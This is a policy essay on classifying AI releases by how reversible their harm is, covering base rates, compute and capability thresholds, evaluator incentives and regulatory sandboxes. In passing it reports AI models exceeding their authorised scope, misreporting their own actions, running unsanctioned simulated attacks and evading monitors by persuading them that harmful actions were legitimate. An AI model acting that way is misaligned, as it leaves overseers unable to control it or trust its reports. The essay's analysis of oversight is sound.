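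These figures are less impressive given how few introduced plants become weeds. Smith (1999), in *Studies on Weed Risk Assessment*, estimated that between 2% and 5.6% of the plants people deliberately bring into Australia do. In a batch of 1,000 plants with 20 future weeds, a screen with 85% accuracy stops 17 of the weeds and 147 harmless plants, so only about one in ten rejected plants would have become a weed. Smith, Mark Lonsdale and Jim Fortune made the same objection in a journal article that year, and argued that whether to act on such predictions depends on how much is lost by admitting a weed and by rejecting a harmless plant.

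With Smith's own numbers, the screen blocks 8.6 harmless plants for every weed it stops, so it is better than admitting every plant if letting in a weed does more than 8.6 times as much harm as rejecting a harmless plant. It also reduces the share of weeds among admitted plants from 2% to about 0.4%. So the base-rate objection is correct about how many rejections are mistaken, but it doesn't show that the screen is a bad policy.

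In 2007 Reuben Keller, David Lodge and David Finnoff modelled the costs and benefits of the Australian programme. They used a base rate of 5.4%, which comes from YubaNet's figures of 1,366 invasive species among 25,360 introduced ones. Their assumptions favoured importers, with a low estimate of the damage weeds do and a high estimate of what traded plants are worth. The benefits still far outweighed the costs, O'Donnell reported in *More aggressive import screening is cost-effective, says study*. Screening costs only about $213,000 a year, and most of the policy's cost is the lost trade in harmless plants.

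A later American screen derived its cut-off from costs. *Cost-sensitive risk assessment for invasive plants in the United States* (2017) put the trade value of a new species at $281,000 to $410,000 and the loss from an invasion at $6.4 million to $9.3 million. Dividing the first by the second gives a maximum acceptable risk of about 4%, by the same reasoning that produced the 5% cut-off in the two-period example. The screen caught only 59% of weeds and wrongly flagged 23% of other plants, but it was still worth $100,000 to $140,000 for each species assessed, because admitting an invasive plant costs about 23 times as much as rejecting a harmless one.

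The Australian designers set their cut-offs by score instead. Caley, Lonsdale and Pheloung worked backwards from those cut-off scores and found them consistent with a high expected cost of admitting a weed. Specialists still disagree about whether the system works well enough. *Weed risk assessment*, a 2012 review, argues that such screens are usually too inaccurate given how few of the plants screened would become weeds, even after counting costs and benefits. *Weed Risk Assessments Are an Effective Component of Invasion Risk Management*, by Gordon, Flory and colleagues, defends the screens against a similar critique from 2015.

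Part of the disagreement is about how researchers measured the accuracy. The original trial used 370 plants, all growing in Australia and 77% of them already weeds. Smith found that the screen rated none of the trial's harmless grasses or daisies as safe to admit, which suggests that it stops weeds in those families partly by refusing the whole family. Lonsdale (2010), in *Pest risk assessment and invasion pathways*, adds that researchers sometimes test a screen on the same species they used to design it, and that the people scoring a plant may already know it is a weed. Researchers may also drop species about which too little is known, which officials can't do with a real application.

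This problem is harder for AI evaluators than for botanists, who can check their questions against hundreds of known weeds. Hardly any AI models have a confirmed record of catastrophic harm, so nobody can say whether a test for it catches 90% of dangerous models or 40%. Nobody knows the base rate of dangerous models either. A regulator can still use the arithmetic to see how much its decision depends on each guess, but it should not present the result as a measurement.

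### Compute, capability and damage

Most proposed cut-offs for AI are based on the computing power used in training, the results of capability tests, or the number of deaths or dollars at stake.

The EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. It imposes extra duties on these models but does not require prior approval. Developers can estimate this number before training starts, and outsiders can roughly check it, but it is a weak measure of what a model can do. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability each year, then after three years a model could match one exactly on the line with an eighth of the computing power, and the rule would miss it. A distilled model can also stay below the line, because it imitates abilities that another developer paid to train. Conversely,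 a model trained on filtered data may cross the line but lack the knowledge that worries the regulator. To correct some of these errors, the Act lets developers contest the presumption and lets the European Commission designate models below the line as posing systemic risk.

Capability tests come closer to what matters, but they cover only the skills that someone thought to test. A regulator with a cut-off for exploit-writing alone might have cleared Kimi K3.1 Pro, despite its strong results on simulated network attacks. A model can also score low because testers didn't try hard enough to bring out its abilities. DeepSeek V4-Pro would have scored low if AISI's testers had given up when it first refused. Tests can also lead a regulator to block a model wrongly, if it reaches the cut-off only on undefended networks like those in AISI's tests.

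A cut-off based on deaths or dollars, like the one in OpenAI's April 2025 framework, uses the outcome people care about, but before a release that outcome can only be forecast. If the regulator asks whether a model *could* contribute to thousands of deaths, almost any capable model exceeds the cut-off, because someone can imagine a way for it to do so. If the regulator asks what is *likely*, a model with a 1% chance of killing 100,000 people may fall below the cut-off, although that is 1,000 deaths on average. Such a cut-off also misses harm that builds up slowly. The $72 million that the public-benefits tool underpaid families is far below OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions.

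| Cut-off | When anyone can know it | Typical false clearance | Typical false block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | A small distilled model with a dangerous skill | A large model trained on filtered data |
| Tested capability | After training, if the testers try hard enough | A skill nobody tested, or one that retraining brings out | A model that succeeds only against undefended targets |
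| Deaths or dollars | Only as a forecast until the harm occurs | An unlikely catastrophe, or many small losses | Any capable model with an imaginable route to disaster |

In Kaivanto's model, compute and capability are both tests, while damage belongs in K. Compute is cheaper and faster to measure than capability, but it is a cruder test. A regulator that treats the damage figure as a separate requirement will tend to ignore probability, whereas one that uses it to set the pass mark on the capability test accounts for both damage and probability.

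A regulator can use a cheaper test, such as a compute threshold, to decide which releases must take the more accurate capability test. Suppose the threshold catches 95% of the dangerous releases in the original 1,000 and wrongly flags 30% of the safe ones. About 307 releases then go on to the 90% capability test. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, the regulator blocks about 30 safe releases, compared with 99 using the capability test alone, and nearly 700 developers never have to take the second test. However, the regulator misses an average of 1.45 dangerous releases instead of 1.

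Leaving aside the cost of testing, the compute line is worth having only if K is below 154. Above that, the line does more harm through extra misses than it prevents by avoiding false blocks. K may well be below 154 for a hosted model that its provider can switch off. It is more likely to be above 154 for an open-weight release, because a false clearance can't be withdrawn. If it is above, the regulator should test capabilities even in models that fall under the compute line.

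## Who should assign the class

The developer, a government agency, a paid evaluator or a standing panel of experts could assign the class. Whoever does so has to run the tests, choose the pass mark and decide what to do with a borderline score.

| Body | Knowledge | Speed | Incentives | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Best, since it has the training records and can run any test | Hours or days | Gains from a lenient class and bears only part of the harm | To owners and courts, mostly after the harm |
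| Government agency | Depends on whom it can hire and what it can demand | Weeks or months | Blamed more for false clearances than for false blocks | To courts and elected politicians |
| Paid evaluator | Good, if the developer gives it deep access | Weeks or months | Wants its client to hire it again | To whoever signs the contract |
| Standing expert panel | Broad but second-hand | Months, since members have other jobs | Little money at stake, but members may have ties to industry | Weak, unless it publishes its reasons |

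### What developers know and what they stand to gain

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other whether it reported what it had done. OpenAI confirmed the decision the day the Wall Street Journal broke the story, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

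This is fairly good evidence that a developer can classify against its own interest. OpenAI gave up a launch just before its annual developer event, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. OpenAI also acted before any outsider had the model. In August it had paused parts of its work on Astra over cyber risks. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called that pause possibly the first public case of its kind.

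But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's bar is in the right place. On September 3 the company had released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level of cyber capability under its own framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains why the company decided that stronger protections made the release safe enough. The UK AI Security Institute then found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both of OpenAI's decisions may have been right, but the same company chose the tests, set the bar and announced the results.

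In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a government should have made it. Competitors may be less careful, and OpenAI apparently took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. Jackson also notes that OpenAI will build later versions on the same base model. Cancelling the launch therefore protected users but did not settle what OpenAI does with the model internally, where its agents had already caused trouble.

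An honest developer can still choose the wrong cut-off. In the two-period example, society should accept an irreversible release at any risk up to 5%. If the developer collects the whole benefit but expects to pay for only a fifth of the harm, the release is worth it to the developer at any risk up to 25%.

Developers can also reach the right answer with a poor argument. In August 2026, Anthropic concluded in a risk report that, as of July 15, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed that part of the report in October, working only from the company's internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low but judged the report inadequate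 for confidently ruling out misalignment.

Akinai reports their reasons in *Anthropic gives six METR evaluators employee-level access* (2026, in Japanese). METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It doubted that the report's methods would reliably detect a higher risk. For instance, Anthropic had used a benchmark of covert abilities to estimate whether a model could evade the company's internal monitoring. The benchmark didn't cover some tactics, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate, and models used such tactics in later incidents.

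A classification based on what a model can't do is no longer valid when a stronger model arrives. METR's agreement with Anthropic about July's models is therefore a weak reason to let Anthropic classify the next ones alone.

METR had reached a similar verdict on the previous risk report, in which Anthropic argued, partly from a staff survey, that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research and development in a catastrophic way. METR (2026) found the survey too small and its questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

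The November review matters most for classification. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the July models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two parties can therefore agree on the size of a risk and still disagree on its class, and in this case nobody had the authority to settle the disagreement.

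A developer also does not always know what its own safeguards are doing. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations with its models from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web reported this in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, drawing on the August risk report. Anthropic disclosed the failure itself, which counts in its favour, but a regulator who relied on the company's word during those eleven months would have been misinformed.

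### Self-classification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act lets providers classify some of their own systems. Under Article 6, the provider of a system for one of the listed high-risk uses may declare the system exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm and does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves work that a person has already finished;
- detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement;
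- prepares material for a later assessment.

Software that files job applications by department might qualify for the exemption, but software that ranks the applicants would not. A system that profiles people never qualifies.

The Act as passed in 2024 checks this power in two ways. Before selling the system, the provider must write down its assessment and register the system in an EU database. A national authority can demand the assessment and evaluate the system itself if it has good reason to doubt the provider's classification. It can order the provider to meet the high-risk rules and fine a provider that misclassified its system to escape them.

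Many misclassifications will probably be honest mistakes. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute for Europe tried to classify 106 companies' AI systems under a draft of the Act. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not, and could not clearly place the other 40%. Deliberate evasion depends on how often the authority checks. If it checks one declaration in 50, the fine has to exceed 50 times what the provider saves by cheating to make cheating unprofitable.

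The check comes after the system is on the market. That is tolerable for hiring software, because the authority can order changes and rejected applicants can apply again or claim compensation. If a developer publishes a model's weights, people would already have downloaded them by the time the authority ordered changes. A scheme can therefore use the EU's method for the trial track, but a developer shouldn't be able to exempt itself from the approval track.

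### Evaluators and the people who pay them

The best evidence on paid evaluators comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under a scheme that began in 1996, certain polluting plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement, carried out with the regulator.

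They took 473 plants and randomly put 233 of them under new rules, leaving the rest under the old ones. The new rules changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants could no longer choose.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, whatever they found.
3. Technical staff revisited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
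4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements more closely earned more.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference came from the rules and not from better auditors.

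Plant emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a moderate drop relative to the spread between plants, and most of the fall came from the worst polluters. The regulator rarely punished small violations but did act on extreme ones, so an honest report mainly exposed plants far over the limit to punishment.

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it is unclear how much random assignment or the central fee would achieve alone. Gujarat's regulator nevertheless adopted random assignment for its auditors in 2015.

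AI companies now have something close to Gujarat's old system. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture, a consulting firm, would place evaluators inside Anthropic to test models and safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic chose Accenture and pays it directly. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) points out that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government money, but no such fund exists yet. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but its evaluation team may well depend on Anthropic.

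METR's problem is a different one. Its review staff had no obvious fee to lose, but Anthropic decides what they may see. In October 2026 the company gave six METR staff access close to that of its own risk assessors, in what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as part of a wider plan to embed outsiders. According to Akinai, Anthropic sorts evaluators into three levels:

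| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for one narrow question, as Anthropic decides | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | Wider | No approval needed; Anthropic may remove certain kinds of information, and the evaluator may comment on the removal |
| 3 (METR) | Similar to an employee's | As for level 2 |

Anthropic makes the final decision on whether a passage belongs to a category that may be removed. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep confidential information from helping competitors. That is a legitimate reason, but readers have to take the conclusions largely on trust.

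Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks the arrangement is worthless as a check because METR has too few staff, its people have strong social ties to AI company employees (which METR itself discloses), and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The last objection is the hardest to answer. METR's reviews have been critical enough that the charge of friendliness looks overstated, but Anthropic doesn't have to act on criticism from a reviewer it invited. In Gujarat, honest readings reduced pollution because a regulator could punish the plants.

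The trial's first two reforms would transfer easily. Developers could pay a levy into a fund, and an agency could assign the evaluators. But assigning them at random would achieve less than it did in Gujarat because so few organisations can do the work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one exercise. With so few evaluators and companies, they would all soon know one another.

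Repeat measurements are harder to copy for AI. A second team can rerun a hacking test and compare scores, but it can't check a judgement that a model is unlikely to deceive its developer this way, because there is no true reading to compare it with. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field has no settled methods for measuring this risk and that companies' claims are too vague to verify. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can spot a lenient evaluator. This could partly replace Gujarat's repeat visits, provided the company being evaluated doesn't control what is redacted. An agency with clearance to read the full version could decide that instead.

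Thorough outside review also takes time. When the biosecurity group SecureBio reviewed the chemical and biological sections of Anthropic's February report, it received 110 pages of extra material and asked the company more than 70 further questions over two months, according to Akinai. A regulator can't wait that long to classify every chatbot update.

### Agencies and expert panels

Unlike the evaluators, a government agency can demand documents and stop a release. It also learns where trouble is likely. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes a second experiment by the Gujarat researchers, in which the regulator roughly doubled its inspections of some plants. The extra visits, mostly assigned at random, did little. The paper estimates that visits the regulator chose for itself cut about three times as much pollution, because inspectors already had a good idea which plants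 were the worst.

An AI agency would start without that experience, and might only be able to run the tests that a developer's setup allows, as happened with Kimi K3. Agencies also answer to governments that have industrial policies, and the US exemption for American open-weight models came from the White House. So although an agency is the best body to make the final decision, it is poorly suited to drafting it.

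Expert panels can bring in knowledge of pathogens or power grids that neither a developer nor an agency has on staff, and their members don't lose their jobs over an unwelcome answer. But they rely on material prepared by others and meet rarely, which is why American drug regulation uses them as advisers. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) found that the US Food and Drug Administration departed from about a fifth of its advisory committees' recommendations between 2008 and 2015, usually to be stricter. Panels are well suited to hearing appeals, because there are few cases and the purpose is to get a fresh reading.

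### Matching the level of decision to the spread of harm

So far, "the agency" could belong to a city, a country or a world body. The economist Wallace Oates argued in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972) that a local government should generally provide whatever affects only its own residents, because places differ in what they need. His argument fits recoverable harms well. Harm from the same benefits tool may be recoverable in a city with free legal advice but not in a city without it.

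Local decisions also make errors easier to see. Suppose ten cities consider a benefits tool and each has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing it. On average one city gets it wrong, and the other nine learn of the problem from its residents' complaints. If a central body with the same error rate decides for all ten, the average number of cities harmed is the same, but each error harms all ten at once and leaves no unaffected city for comparison.

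Even after a hosted model spreads worldwide, each country can still choose whether to allow it. In spring 2023, OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after the Italian data protection authority objected, without disrupting service elsewhere.

Open weights remove that choice. If ten countries judge a dangerous model independently, each with a 10% chance of clearing it, the chance that at least one does is

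1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

and one is enough. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this *The Unilateralist's Curse*. The most optimistic judge decides for everyone, even if all ten mean well.

Some countries may put their own interests first. A country that is home to a developer might receive half the benefit of a release and suffer a tenth of the harm. By the same calculation as for the developer, it should accept a risk of up to 25% if it considers only itself, although the right limit for the world is 5%. A stricter country that expects its neighbour to allow the release anyway has little reason to refuse, since it would lose the industry and still suffer any harm. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams competing to build powerful AI and finds that risk rises as the teams learn more about one another's progress. If countries behave similarly, publishing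 every evaluation score could make the race worse.

The obvious remedy is a single international body that assigns the class, but its errors would apply everywhere. Adopting the American exemption for open weights would exempt them worldwide, and if the body were too strict, nobody would be free to show that a blocked model was harmless.

The first half of this objection is weaker than it sounds for irreversible releases, because a permissive country's error already affects every country. If one classifier wrongly clears a dangerous model 10% of the time, at least one of ten separate classifiers will clear it 65% of the time. The second half is stronger. Requiring all ten to agree would nearly eliminate false clearances, but if each also has a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a safe model, 65% of safe models would be blocked.

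A majority vote does far better on both counts. The chance that six or more of the ten wrongly clear the same model is about one in 7,000, if their errors are independent. In practice, the ten would read many of the same test results, and when a shared test is wrong, ten votes are hardly better than one. Funding separate tests is therefore a more urgent task for an international arrangement than choosing the voting rule. No country has agreed to let others outvote it on AI releases, and until some do, a national agency can control only the developers within its reach.

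### A workable division of the job

Each body can do the part it is suited to.

1. **The developer proposes the class** and shows how it would undo the harm. It has the evidence, and making it carry the burden of proof settles in advance the dispute between Thierer and the Wingspread camp. For a published list of actions, such as releasing the weights of a capable model, the approval track is the starting point whatever the developer proposes.
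2. **The agency, or an evaluator the agency has assigned, can raise the class.** An evaluator's raise takes effect at once but lapses after, say, 30 days unless the agency confirms it. Without that limit, every additional evaluator would add false blocks, as in the case of the ten countries.
3. **A panel hears appeals.** The agency draws members for each case from a standing list, leaving out anyone with a financial interest, and the panel publishes its reasons by a fixed date. A recoverable trial can carry on in the meantime. An irreversible action has to wait.
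4. **The agency decides when they disagree**, with one restriction. It may keep an action on the approval track against the panel's advice if it publishes its reasons, but it may not move an irreversible action to the trial track over the panel's objection.

The restriction leans towards caution and makes it harder for a minister to clear a favoured company. It will cause some unnecessary reviews, but these do much less harm than unnecessary refusals.

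City or regional agencies could fill the agency's role for trials whose harm stays local. Releases that cross borders need at least a national agency, and preferably several that have agreed to pause when one of them raises an alarm.

Under these rules, if an agency had assigned METR to the case, METR could have acted on its doubt about Anthropic's early warning threshold by raising the class of the company's internal use of those models for AI research. Anthropic could have replied with the evidence it kept out of the public version, and the agency would have had to decide within the month whether the threshold had been crossed.

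## Running supervised trials and correcting recoverable harm

Actions on the trial track need an agency to run the trials, and financial regulators have the most practice at this. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms in the UK, opened the first regulatory sandbox in June 2016. The idea came from the government's chief scientific adviser, who modelled it on clinical trials of new drugs, according to Ahern's *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025).

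### From application to exit

The FCA tests only products whose makers apply. Its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) lists the conditions. The firm's business must fall under UK financial regulation, its product must be genuinely new and offer consumers an identifiable benefit, and the firm must need a live test and be ready to run one. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* also include whether the firm could compensate customers. The FCA accepted 50 of the 146 applications in the first two rounds, and 41 firms went on to test.

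The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* describes a first check that takes two to three weeks and allows no appeal, then a full assessment that takes eight to twelve weeks and includes review by a panel of senior staff. A sandbox for AI would also need to require evidence that the developer can undo the harm. The developer could provide much of this evidence by demonstrating a rollback, and could also reverse a batch of sample decisions.

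The FCA's *Default standards for sandbox testing parameters* suggest that a trial last three to six months and strictly cap the number of customers, but include enough of them to produce statistically relevant data. The cap conflicts with the need for data, and a smaller trial is not always safer.

Suppose an AI adviser has 5,000 trial users, who normally make about 10 serious complaints a week. The agency will stop the trial if it receives 20 or more in one week. If complaints arrive at random, this rule wrongly stops about 9% of six-month trials in which there is no fault. If a fault doubles the rate of complaints, the agency stops the trial after about two weeks on average, by which time the fault has harmed about 19 people.

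With only 500 users, the normal rate is one complaint a week, and the agency must set the threshold at 5 to keep false alarms about as rare. The same fault then takes an average of 19 weeks to notice and harms about 19 people. In a quarter of cases, the six months end before the alarm goes off, and the firm may launch the faulty product to everyone.

The agency must also decide which rules to relax. The FCA's usual tool is a restricted licence, which lets a firm do regulated business only up to the volumes in its test plan. The FCA can also waive particular rules, give a firm individual guidance, or promise in writing not to take enforcement action. In a scheme based on reversibility, the agency can ask whether the harm from relaxing a rule could be undone. A firm that skips a long application form can fill it in later, but leaked health records can't be made private again, so the rules protecting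 them should stay in force during the trial.

Each firm in the UK sandbox gets a case officer, who helps design the test and follows its progress. Other safeguards depend on the product. Some firms had to hold extra capital or let testers try to break into their systems. When software gave financial advice, a qualified adviser reviewed the advice.

Every firm also needs an exit plan, so it can close the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. One firm used its plan in the first year because too few customers had signed up. For an AI trial, the plan should also state the results that would end the test, such as the 20 complaints above. A firm with money and a launch date at stake will find it hard to agree on that number once complaints are coming in.

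Under the FCA's compensation rule, ordinary consumers should not bear the risks of a test. They can complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, and a national compensation scheme covers them if the firm fails. Sophisticated customers may agree to limit their claims, where the law permits. Several firms tested sending money abroad by converting it into a digital currency and back, and the FCA often made them guarantee full refunds if the money went missing.

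A cap on users makes such guarantees affordable because it limits the total the firm might have to pay. If 10,000 customers can each lose at most £500, the firm needs £5 million in reserve. No firm could calculate the reserve needed for an unrestricted launch.

When the test ends, the firm has three months to send the FCA a report. If the test went well, the firm can apply to lift the restrictions on its licence. For AI, a successful trial should not count as approval for an irreversible action, such as publishing the model's weights.

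The FCA keeps firms' proposals confidential. This protects trade secrets, but competitors can then repeat a mistake the regulator has already seen. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* notes that supervisors often write up the lessons of a sandbox, but that some share them only within government. An agency could at least publish a list of trials that ended early, with the cause and the number of people harmed in each, without describing the product in detail.

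### Limits that move with the evidence

A fixed cap doesn't adjust to the trial's results, but a cap that the agency raises whenever a firm sounds confident does little to constrain the firm. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024, revised November 2025), Koh and Sanguanmoo work out how a cap should change.

In the model, a firm decides how far to develop or deploy a technology, and nobody can scale it back afterwards. More of the technology is better if it is beneficial and worse if it is harmful. The firm and the regulator both learn as deployment grows, but the firm learns more and is willing to take more risk. The regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned or how much extra risk it would accept.

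The regulator's best policy is to put no tax on deployment up to a limit and forbid anything beyond it. To find the limit, the regulator asks where it would stop if it controlled deployment itself and had only its own evidence. It chooses the stopping level ℓ that makes

E[V(μ, ℓ)]

as large as possible, where V is the expected value to society of deployment up to ℓ, μ is the probability that the technology is beneficial, and E means an average over what the regulator might still learn. The limit rises when the regulator's own evidence improves and falls when it gets worse. As the 2024 version of *Robust Technology Regulation* put it, the boundary must respond "only to changes in the regulator's belief". The firm's confidence does not count.

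This can be right, even though it may seem wasteful because the firm knows more. Suppose, for example, that a product has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and that each stage of a rollout has a 50% chance of revealing the danger if it exists. Harm grows faster than benefit as the rollout expands, because large-scale harm is harder to repair. Expansion is worthwhile if the probability that the product is dangerous is below B / (B + H), where B is the benefit of a safe product and H is the harm from a dangerous one.

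| Users | Benefit if safe | Harm if dangerous | Risk, if no trouble so far | Highest risk society should accept | Highest risk the firm accepts if it pays a fifth of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 20% | 33% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 600 | 11% | 14% | 45% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 24,000 | 6% | 4% | 17% |

The risk falls at every stage, so the firm sincerely becomes more confident and would expand to 100,000 users. Society should stop at 10,000, because the acceptable risk has fallen faster than the actual risk. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this "weak optimism": the firm is confident enough to continue, but a regulator with the same information would stop. They show that without a hard limit, losses can grow without bound if the possible harm keeps outgrowing the benefit.

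A popular argument in the AI industry, made by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman among others, is that the best way to make an AI system safe is to release it gradually and learn from experience. Koh and Sanguanmoo reply that without strict regulation, a little learning can be worse than none, because a run of good luck may lead a firm to take a risk it would otherwise have refused.

Below the limit, the regulator should leave the firm's incentives alone. When a firm that likes risk more than the regulator does wants to stop, the regulator would want to stop too if it saw the same evidence. A subsidy spoils this signal by paying the firm to continue despite bad news. Koh and Sanguanmoo think that some real sandboxes have in effect paid such a subsidy. They cite the law professor Hilary Allen (2025), whose *Regulatory Sandboxes* describes financial regulators becoming cheerleaders for the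 firms they admitted.

Another advantage of the moving limit is that, in the model, the regulator has no incentive to abandon it. Under many other rules, the regulator can do better by changing the terms after seeing how the firm behaves, and a firm that expects this will adjust its behaviour.

The result has some limits as a guide to real trials:

- A firm may stop because it has run out of customers or money, like the FCA's participant. That tells the regulator little about danger.
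- The model takes the regulator's evidence as given, but in practice much of it comes from the firm. A developer that chooses which results to report can raise its own limit, so the agency needs some evidence that the developer doesn't control, such as complaints sent directly to the agency.
- Nobody can scale the technology back in the model. On the trial track somebody can, so the regulator can allow a looser limit than the formula suggests.

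Koh and Sanguanmoo also warn that regulators can set these limits too strictly, as critics say they do for drug trials, or too loosely, as critics say they do for AI.

A related paper, *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), models learning from both using a technology and waiting, which earlier economic models had treated separately. In its model, the best guarantee comes from a cap on how fast the technology can grow, which the regulator adjusts as it learns. For example, a cap of one doubling a month would let a trial grow from 1,000 users to 64,000 in six months. Developers constantly update hosted AI products, so an adjustable cap would suit these products better than the two-stage policy of Guerreiro and colleagues, in which one test leads to one decision.

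### Schemes in Europe and America

The EU AI Act requires every member state to set up a sandbox or join another's. A July 2026 amendment moved the deadline from August 2, 2026 to August 2, 2027 (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *Testbed Europe*, 2026). The amendment also allows the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, to run a sandbox for the whole Union.

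Lawyers and engineers disagree about whether an EU sandbox can relax legal rules during a test. Ahern thinks it can't. Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes*, read the Act as allowing temporary exceptions from some duties, such as keeping documents or logs, if fundamental rights are not at risk. Under the Act, participants who follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith face no administrative fines, but they remain liable for damage to other people. The authority can also suspend a test if nobody can reduce a serious risk enough. These are sensible terms for recoverable harms, because a developer who is protected from fines may still have to pay if the test hurts someone.

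The larger problem may be attracting developers. Joining is voluntary, and Ahern points out that finishing does not create a legal presumption that a system complies with the Act. A company might prefer to follow published technical standards, which do create one. Buscemi and colleagues see more value in the exit report, which a company can use as supporting evidence in later audits.

The EU AI Act's closest equivalent to a reversibility test applies outside its sandboxes. As passed in 2024, the Act lets providers test certain high-risk systems in real conditions for up to six months, with a possible six-month extension. One condition is that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. An agency could adopt this condition almost unchanged in its entry test. For a hiring tool, a recruiter would have to be able to reopen a rejected application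 while the job is still vacant.

On December 4, 2026, EU governments also agreed a recommendation on sandboxes in all fields, not only AI. It asks governments to set clear conditions on eligibility, liability and exit, and to have procedures for suspending or ending tests that fail or could cause harm (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). It also encourages joint guidance on evaluating sandboxes. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, notes that the Commission's September proposal for the recommendation was non-binding, but hopes it could simplify regulation from the bottom up.

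The recommendation also encourages cross-border sandboxes, though their record is discouraging. In October 2020, a network of financial regulators invited firms to apply for tests in several countries. Allen reports that 38 firms applied, 9 passed the assessments and 2 reached live testing. The network has not run a second round.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can give a company up to two years of relief, which may include exemptions from state law, a cap on fines, or time to fix a breach before a penalty applies. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the office spent its first six months on mental health, and legislators then passed a law on mental health chatbots. This is decent evidence that lawmakers can learn from a sandbox, although they might have learned the same from hearings. Banta (2026) reported in *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* that the office was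 still letting companies test under customised oversight in September 2026. Its waivers cover only Utah law, so they don't protect a company from California law if its chatbot harms a user there.

The UK's medicines regulator runs the AI Airlock, a sandbox for AI medical devices that are not yet formally approved. Its second phase ran from April 2025 to May 2026, according to GMJ News' *UK medicines regulator completes second phase of AI sandbox* (2026). This is a useful way for an AI regulator to connect supervised trials with prior approval, because a device maker can gather evidence under supervision and then use it to apply for permission.

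The most generous scheme, the SANDBOX Act, is still only a proposal. US senator Ted Cruz introduced it in September 2025. It would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers of federal rules and renew them for up to ten years in total.

| Scheme | Stage | Length of test | Relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK financial sandbox | Running since 2016 | About 6 months | Restricted licence, and sometimes waivers or guidance |
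| EU AI Act | National deadline August 2027 | Set in each plan | No fines for following the plan in good faith; anything more is disputed |
| Utah | Running since 2024 | Up to 2 years | Exemptions, capped fines, time to fix breaches |
| UK AI Airlock | Second phase ended May 2026 | 13 months for that phase | Evidence-gathering before formal approval |
| US SANDBOX Act | Proposed | 2 years, renewable up to 10 | Waivers of federal rules |

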